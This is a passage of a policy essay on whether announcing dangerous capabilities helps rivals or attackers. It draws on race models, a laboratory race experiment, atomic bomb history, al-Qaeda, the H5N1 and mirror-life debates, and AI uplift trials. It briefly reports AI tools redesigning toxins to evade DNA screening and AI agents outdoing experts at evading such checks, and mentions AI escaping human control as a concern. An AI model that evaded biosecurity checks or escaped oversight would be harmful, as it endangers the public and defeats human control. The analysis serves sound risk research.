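Gan's result differs from that of Armstrong's two-team race, where equal teams were the most dangerous, because Armstrong's teams can still win by cutting safety. Nobody can win in Gan's model, since every gain is shared. If a laboratory announces a capability without sharing how it works, there is still a race to win. Even open publication would fall short of the model's ideal, as Gan acknowledges, because laboratories publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a rule for all, since its competitors slow down only partly.

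### A race in the laboratory

Researchers have little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

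Only players who won the race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. A winner's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected each person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model, and found that this group differed from the two riskier ones.

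The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned ones had failed. The clearest finding is that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, depending on the regression. In the planned analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

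The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third in one regression (*p* = 0.048). A similar regression that left out the player's opening move gave a smaller, non-significant effect (*p* = 0.11). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead slightly more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead. The data would fit equally well if some people simply play aggressively, since those who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later.

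Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each move depends on everything both players did before it. They also note that the game was short, had only two players and put only the risk-taker's own earnings at stake. An AI disaster could harm millions of people outside the race. Unlike a person playing alone online for a small payment, companies have boards, customers and regulators, and some employees would object to an unsafe decision or resign over it.

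The experiment's main limitation for judging capability announcements is that players could always see each other's moves and progress. Without secret races for comparison, it can't show whether an announcement makes a rival less careful. A follow-up could hide progress from randomly chosen pairs and let some players reveal theirs, truthfully or not. If players do copy each other, those who see a rival take risks may take risks too, but copying would also support the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

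### People outside the race

Race models leave out governments and the public, who may gain more than competitors do from learning about dangerous capabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, made this argument in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development.

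He expected governments to act mainly on what they knew about dangerous capabilities. Developers need the information too, because a company that underestimates its own model will protect it badly. The people pushing AI forward fastest already understand what it can do, so a published evaluation mostly informs everyone else. This argument fits the search model, in which news had little effect on rivals who were already convinced.

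Christiano also thought that acceleration now would partly reverse itself, because early investment uses up easy improvements and makes later progress slower. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and that a day at that later stage, when systems are more dangerous and people are working harder on safety, would be worth about twice as much as a day now. On those figures, the gain and the loss cancel out. But he considered any later slowdown from zero to nine-tenths of a day plausible, and if there is none, nothing offsets the loss.

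Christiano's argument applies better to rivals than to attackers. He was mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and he weighed better public understanding against faster development. A criminal who learns from an evaluation that a model can find flaws in hospital software can do harm without speeding up AI development, so the ratio of five to ten doesn't automatically apply to hacking or biological weapons.

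### Whom withholding delays

A developer that announces a dangerous capability often withholds the model, hoping to delay attackers while defenders prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines when this works. Attackers with enough money or skill may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital's security staff often can't do any of these.

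In the model, each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate. The main example assumes that this takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. Whenever attackers are faster on average, withholding the AI model leaves them with the capability for longer than defenders. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the AI model at the start would therefore have increased defenders' access by 50 percentage points and attackers' access by 39.

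This doesn't mean the developer should release it. Unskilled attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain nearly its full benefit, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Commey compared four options: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open-weight release with safeguards, and open-weight release with very few safeguards. Each was best under some assumptions, and how often each was best depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

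Early access for defenders helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and the release comes six months after they get access, they finish in time in about 52% of cases, using the attackers' rate from Commey's example. Without a public release, the figure would rise only to 68%, because attackers could still find a substitute first.

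Commey assumes these rates rather than estimating them from data, and an announcement might change them. In the model, groups that value a capability more put more effort into finding a substitute, so news that the capability exists could shorten the search for both attackers and defenders. The news would harm defenders most if attackers had more money to spend on the search.

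## What weapons programmes learned from announcements and from silence

Letters and decrees from past weapons programmes show how governments and armed groups reacted to news of a dangerous capability. They are more reliable than memoirs on this because their writers did not yet know the outcome. The atomic bomb is the best documented case, and its history includes published findings, a sudden halt to publication, a public demonstration and a great deal of spying.

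### The pact that failed

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a city or a bomb. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that such a bomb was closer to being possible. But nobody had yet shown that each split released enough neutrons.

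Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep findings about nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. In March 1939 only two groups were testing whether fission releases neutrons, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Both found that it does, and the French group published this first result at once. Szilard persuaded his colleagues at Columbia to hold back their papers, and leading physicists in Britain and the United States agreed to join a pact of silence about further results.

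Joliot refused because his team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual promise and feared losing credit and research money to whoever broke it. They had also probably read an American press release that wrongly suggested a group in Washington had already announced their discovery. On April 22, 1939, they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, and Columbia's estimate of two made a chain reaction look barely possible.

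The French figure convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. In Germany, three scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

These readers already knew why a chain reaction would matter and roughly how to look for one, so the paper mainly gave them existence information. This information had a large effect because they had the skill to continue but doubted it was worthwhile, like the undecided rival in the search model. Other laboratories could have repeated the measurement, so a successful pact would probably have delayed them by months rather than years.

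American physicists kept later findings secret more successfully. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the measurement, but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

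Secrecy may get too much credit for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, mentions other explanations. German researchers were divided among themselves, and when the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that the minister decided the scientists weren't serious.

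### A gap in the journals

By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was reading papers on fission before publication and withholding the sensitive ones. This protected the details, but Georgy Flerov, a 28-year-old Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

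Silence is informative only if people expected publication. Suppose a reader of physics journals thinks the probability of a secret foreign project is 0.3. The probability that papers stop is 0.9 if the project exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, since physicists may have left to work on radar. If the papers do stop, the probability of a secret project rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56. In a field where nobody had ever published, silence would be equally likely with or without a project, and the estimate would stay at 0.3. An AI developer therefore reveals more by suddenly leaving out hacking scores it has always published for its models than by never publishing any.

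In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could put nuclear energy to practical use. The chemist Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, replied that a military use was very unlikely during the war. *АТОМНАЯ ЭРА*, a history based on the Academy's archives, records that he, like Flerov, had noticed that Western publications had almost ceased. He said this was the only reason to think others took the work seriously and were doing it in secret.

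Khlopin and Flerov both concluded from the journals that other countries were probably trying to build a bomb, but they gave opposite advice. Other countries' attempts didn't prove that a bomb could be built. The Americans didn't know either, since Fermi's team didn't start the first reactor until December 1942.

Flerov's letter probably had less effect than the story told about it suggests. He had already lectured on nuclear weapons to sceptical colleagues in late 1941, and the missing papers made him more determined. Another physicist, V.A. Maslov, had asked for a military programme more than a year earlier, relying mostly on papers published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war, confirmed that he had received a letter from Flerov, but it is less clear whether Stalin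 read the one Flerov sent him.

Meanwhile, spies were supplying much stronger evidence. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on the British government's Maud report, which concluded that a bomb could be built with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, identifies the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria as the first to tell Stalin of British and American plans, in early 1942. Kaftanov later recalled that Flerov's letter and the intelligence reports together had led him to propose a research centre.

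The result was modest. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered the Academy to resume its research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped to show in 1940 that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium, wrote in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book that it was unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Given the intelligence, Moscow would probably have started a small project without the letter.

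### Hiroshima

Soviet leaders received information about the bomb for almost four years before the United States used it. The table is based on Holloway's account of what they learned and how they responded.

| Date | What reached Moscow | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | the Maud report | none |
| 1942 | further intelligence, including on German work; Flerov's letters | a small research project |
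| late 1944 to mid-1945 | Klaus Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos on plutonium and the bomb's design | in May 1945, a request for about 400 more people |
| August 1945 | the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | the state's highest priority; over 600,000 people by 1951 |

The Soviet project therefore had most of the method before Hiroshima but got most of its money afterwards. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to Lavrenti Beria describing enormous progress abroad and calling the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944). Holloway estimates that the whole project still employed no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a special committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale"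 and not to worry about the cost.

One reason for the change is that Hiroshima was a signal that could not be faked, whereas Beria had suspected that the British documents were a trap because they seemed too good. Even so, the first news reports of the bombing did not convince everyone. Heisenberg, interned in England with other German physicists, heard about the bomb on the BBC's six o'clock news and thought some amateur had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news the group accepted that the bomb was real and began discussing how much material it needed.

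But doubt can't explain everything, since Kurchatov had considered the Maud report serious work as early as 1942. Hiroshima also changed what a bomb was worth. Holloway thinks the bomb's power surprised Stalin, who feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. In the search model, if a rival already gives success a probability of 0.9, certainty raises its expected return for half a year's work only from 27 to 30. If the prize also triples, the return rises to 90. A demonstration can therefore speed up even a convinced rival by making the capability look more valuable. The simple model leaves out this effect because it fixes the prize.

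Peace in Europe is not a sufficient explanation either. The end of the war freed people and factories, but Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more staff in the month Germany surrendered.

### What the Smyth report added

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published a history of the Manhattan Project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the *Smyth Report*. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote it, explained in the preface that secrecy had forced him to omit many developments.

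General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, allowed the Smyth Report to describe which ways of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how. He expected newspapers to reveal this general picture (direction information, in our terms) anyway, and released it to protect the details (method information). Critics at the time argued that the general picture was the valuable part, because anyone who set out on the right route would discover the details.

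Soviet translators soon produced a careful Russian edition. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that it included a sentence about a serious problem at the American reactors. Officials had deleted that sentence from the second American edition, which may have drawn attention to the problem.

The Smyth report's benefit to the Soviet programme is hard to separate from that of espionage. Peierls thought Soviet scientists gained from knowing that the bomb would work, and that secret and public information, including the report, helped them choose among possible methods. Kurchatov already had much better sources, but he wasn't allowed to share them with most of his colleagues. The report was public, so it probably gave the most help to scientists who had no access to the intelligence. It could also support what the spies had said about the main routes to a bomb, which mattered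 because the designers could not be sure Fuchs was reliable and had to check his description themselves.

Even with all this help, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test. Peierls noted that the Americans had needed about as long from the start of their own project. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but problems shut down the first production reactor for a year. Soviet leaders also didn't know in August 1945 where they would get enough uranium. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide his colleagues found hidden in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. This lag is a poor guide to AI, where a rival needs computing power and skilled staff but no new mining industry.

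Holloway believes the Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen information, though more slowly. He also doubts that telling Stalin about the American bomb in advance, as the physicist Niels Bohr had urged, would have prevented an arms race, because Stalin would still have wanted a bomb of his own. But he thinks President Truman should have told Stalin plainly at their meeting in July 1945 that the United States had an atomic bomb and planned to use it against Japan. Stalin would have learned little new, and relations between the two countries might have suffered less.

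### Al-Qaeda and the enemy's warnings

In the case of al-Qaeda, the warnings came from people trying to prevent an attack. In 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, paid $1,100 for two computers in Kabul. According to ArtsJournal (2004), a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. One held nearly a thousand documents, and its main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Cullison described the find in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

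In a memo of April 15, 1999 to al-Qaeda's military commander, Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

People seeking a weapon rarely say in private where they got the idea. Zawahiri did, and his account is the clearest known example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. As he describes them, the warnings contained no method, only the suggestion that such weapons could be obtained.

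But Zawahiri can't have meant that he had never heard of these weapons. A Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had been world news four years earlier. Harmouch (2026) writes that al-Qaeda's leaders regarded acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an obligation years before the September 2001 attacks, and that bin Laden called it a religious duty. The group might well have pursued biological weapons without the warnings, perhaps later or with less effort. Zawahiri was also writing to a colleague whose support he needed, and may have simplified the story to make neglecting these weapons look like a mistake.

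Al-Qaeda did start a programme, which Zawahiri oversaw, and its members tried to grow anthrax bacteria in Afghanistan, but they never carried out a biological attack. When letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in October 2001, many Americans suspected foreign terrorists, partly because of the slogans in them. The terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that the FBI eventually concluded the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the American government. Ivins already had the training and the access to materials that al-Qaeda lacked.

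The warnings that impressed Zawahiri seem to have exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make. This made the warnings more dangerous in one way, because a group that expected quick success had more reason to start. If they had also mentioned how often such attempts fail, they might have discouraged attackers without giving defenders less reason to prepare.

### Missing cases

These cases are few, and historians know them well because they are striking. Nobody has counted how many of the groups that heard about a new weapon went on to pursue it. If only one of fifty groups that heard the warnings about biological weapons had started a programme, Cullison could still have found the same memo, and the other forty-nine would probably have left no record of their lack of interest.

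The surviving records are also incomplete. The Wilson Center notes that the files of the Soviet special committee were practically closed to researchers for more than forty years. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service was still releasing documents on the project in October 2025. Kaftanov published his recollection of Flerov's letter in 1985, more than four decades after the event.

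The effect of successful secrecy is even harder to find in an archive. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner agreed to hold back a paper in which he predicted that reactors could produce a new material for nuclear energy, the element later named plutonium. Weart thinks the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans, but they never saw it, so no German document could show what they would have done with it.

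## Published demonstrations in biology and chemistry

Biologists usually publish their findings, so they have argued in public over whether to release dangerous ones, whereas historians waited decades to learn how governments with nuclear programmes had reacted to one another. Some of the biologists' debates left a record of votes and written reasons, and the fullest record concerns two studies of bird flu.

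### The announcement in Malta

By early 2012, about 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu had died. Most had caught it from birds, and nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals. On September 12, 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that it could. His team had produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

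Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, by a reporter who was there, describes the talk. Fouchier said the virus spread between ferrets about as easily as seasonal flu. He called this "very bad news" and joked that someone had convinced him to do "something really, really stupid". But he defended the experiment, arguing that people who knew H5N1 could become airborne would have more reason to develop vaccines and fight the virus in birds.

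Fouchier withheld the exact mutations but told several hundred listeners how many there were, roughly where they were, and what general procedure had produced them. His audience therefore knew that the result was possible, and a good deal about which approach had worked, before any government adviser had reviewed the research.

The news became more alarming as it spread. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". On December 9, after health ministers had discussed the virus in Paris, Medical Xpress' *World vigilant after Dutch lab mutates killer virus* (2011) described it as contagious among humans, though nobody had tested this.

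### A unanimous vote and its reversal

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method and submitted his to *Nature*. The American government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a purely advisory committee of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

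On November 30, 2011, the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and mutations, according to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011). The public learned of the request three weeks later from the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board wanted both journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

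The board's members explained their unanimous decision in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They treated the methods as the danger but thought the basic result should be public, because governments could now prepare for a virus that might arise naturally.

This left the problem of getting the details to laboratories that track bird flu. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They concluded that redaction wouldn't work for these papers because nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, sending them securely and keeping them secret across many countries. They also saw no way to build one quickly. Some pointed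 out that the researchers had used well-known methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority concluded that the mutations didn't appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also had new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with other countries.

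The six dissenters thought the modified viruses in Fouchier's manuscript appeared as lethal as the original, and that the paper would make misuse possible in the near term. They also doubted that the paper would help much with surveillance, because laboratories could not yet detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

The majority judged the virus less dangerous in March than it had sounded in Malta, so part of the alarm came from how Fouchier had announced the finding. Outsiders could correct their first impression only after they had seen the evidence, as with the botulinum toxin of 2013.

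CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the NIH accepted the board's advice on April 20, but that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June. No attack based on either is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because biological attacks are rare and a state that used the papers would keep it secret.

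### From a moratorium to a funding ban

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days their work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They eventually extended the pause to a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the government's response over the following decade.

In 2007, the board proposed a system for reviewing research with dangerous uses. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the proposal had still received no official response when the H5N1 studies became news in late 2011. By the end of March 2012, the government had a policy requiring review of federally funded work on any of 15 pathogens and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect one of seven harmful effects, such as greater transmissibility. The announcement of the H5N1 studies seems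 to have prompted this policy within six months, after the proposal alone had failed to produce one in four years.

In October 2014, the White House paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. Publicity about H5N1 had made such experiments controversial, but accidents at government laboratories prompted the pause. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new system of reviews replaced it.

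A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the replacement on July 28, 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

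*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. That harm can include an information hazard. Work that might meet this definition needs an independent review first. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed rules, and an earlier suspension of funding stays in force until they do.

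The policy applies mainly to federally funded research and only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will monitor developments in AI instead. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

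The policy gives journals no new duties and only suggests that they consider stricter reviews of some manuscripts. Most of its controls apply before an experiment starts. The board recommended this in 2012, after finding that it could do little about a completed manuscript whose main result was already public.

### Six cases compared

Other researchers have handled dangerous findings in very different ways.

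| Case | Announcement | Stated reason | Withheld | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | a modified virus killed vaccinated mice | pest control, then a warning | almost nothing | research on deadlier versions and on treatments |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | bird flu can spread through the air between ferrets | better vaccines and surveillance | exact mutations, until publication | one-year moratorium, new American rules |
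| Horsepox, 2018 | a laboratory rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox | a safer smallpox vaccine | very little | a commercial vaccine candidate |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | a drug-design model listed about 40,000 candidates | a warning to drug designers | the new molecules | debate about controls on such models |
| Mirror life, 2024 | a future organism could be catastrophic | prevention | nobody had a method to withhold | conferences, a funding ban |
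| DNA screening, 2025 | AI-redesigned toxins could get past safety checks | repair of the checks | data and code, by level of risk | updated software |

The Australian researchers behind the mousepox study, led by Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, wanted a virus that would make mice infertile, but the one they made killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the researchers said they published partly to warn that someone could misuse the technique. Other scientists replied that earlier papers had made the result predictable. If the critics were right, the paper told experts little new about what was possible, and its main risk was the attention it attracted. An American group later made a deadlier mousepox virus and found a treatment that protected mice from it, so publicity encouraged work on both the threat and the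 defence.

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt the horsepox virus from commercially made DNA, with money from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, whose chief executive co-wrote their paper. The company hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine and advertised its candidate in a press release in 2017, months before the paper appeared. Evans also thought the work would settle whether someone could recreate smallpox in the same way.

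Critics answered that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that most experts believed smallpox could be recreated, so the paper mainly gave potential attackers a worked example. Tonix would receive any profits from the vaccine, while the public would bear nearly all of the added risk. This imbalance creates the kind of bias that makes the unilateralist's curse worse. The 2026 policy covers rebuilding extinct pathogens, but its funding ban doesn't apply to a privately funded study like this one.

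In the 2022 case, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. They took a model they normally used to design medicines and had it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not disclose, make or test any of the new molecules.

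The number 40,000 is therefore a count of predictions. Some of the molecules may be harmless or impossible to make, and an attacker would still need skilled chemists and often controlled ingredients. But the figure is easy to remember, and four years later it was still in a headline, in MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The article also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. From the news alone, people mainly learned that such a search took few resources. An expert could have guessed this, though the researchers said the possibility had not occurred to them in years of designing drugs.

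### A danger announced before anyone could build it

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards building one, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could build one, and recommended against trying.

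The warning about mirror life could have given hostile governments the idea of creating it. But the work would take a decade and a great deal of money, which puts it out of reach of the unskilled groups that publicity is most likely to inspire. The warning was aimed mainly at the few laboratories able to make progress, and no company had yet invested in a product that a ban would destroy. Some chemists objected that broad restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting medicines.

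Nineteen months later, the American policy explicitly included mirror organisms in its funding ban. Officials gave no reason in the policy, but it is hard to see how they would have thought of mirror organisms without the warning. The 2007 proposals on dangerous research took much longer to lead to a rule, perhaps because they threatened work that many laboratories were already doing.

### Tiered access to sensitive data

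Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a known toxin or pathogen. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often failed to recognize their DNA. The team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

The researchers applied coordinated disclosure to biology. Before publishing, they alerted government officials and the makers of screening software, and spent months helping to develop updates. By the time the paper appeared, the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins judged most likely to work. The remaining few percent might still get through, and companies that don't screen their orders gained no protection. More updates will be needed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have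 outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading such checks.

Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organization in Geneva, controls access to the data and code. Applicants explain who they are and why they want the material, and the checks are stricter for more dangerous material. *Science* accepted this arrangement even though it normally expects researchers to share their data with readers.

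The NSABB had called for a system like this in 2012. The Microsoft team had an easier task, since it had months to prepare and its data were useful to a small group of specialists. The bird flu details would have had to reach laboratories in many countries within weeks. Tiered access also becomes harder and riskier as the number of applicants grows, because someone has to judge their honesty and one careless recipient can make the data public for good. Outsiders who fail the checks can't test whether the original claim was true.

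An AI developer could handle its test results the same way, by publishing the conclusion, giving evaluators the scores and letting only a few vetted experts see the questions and the model's answers.

### Two companies announce a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. It did so as a precaution, and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm.

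Neither company had claimed in these statements that its models could help someone build a weapon, though many readers probably took them to mean that. Both companies' frameworks require safeguards when a danger is plausible, so a company may declare that a model has reached a threshold because tests showed a dangerous capability or only because they didn't rule one out.

Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70. These trials were small. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to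 10 participants, so one or two unusually able people could have changed the result.

The declarations were signals that burdened the companies only modestly. Stricter safeguards take money to build and annoy legitimate biologists when they block harmless questions, but both companies kept selling the products. The declarations also helped attackers little, because the models were already available and the statements contained no method. Attackers learned that the companies suspected their chatbots could help, and that the companies were now watching for such requests.

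### What the uplift trials found

Larger trials followed, and their results differ widely according to the task.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | questions and coding on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | a small group of novices | a written plan, in five hours | no significant difference between two AI models |

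*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants then worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

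Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few completions, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

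Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' chats and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the laboratory work may have been as high as 41%.

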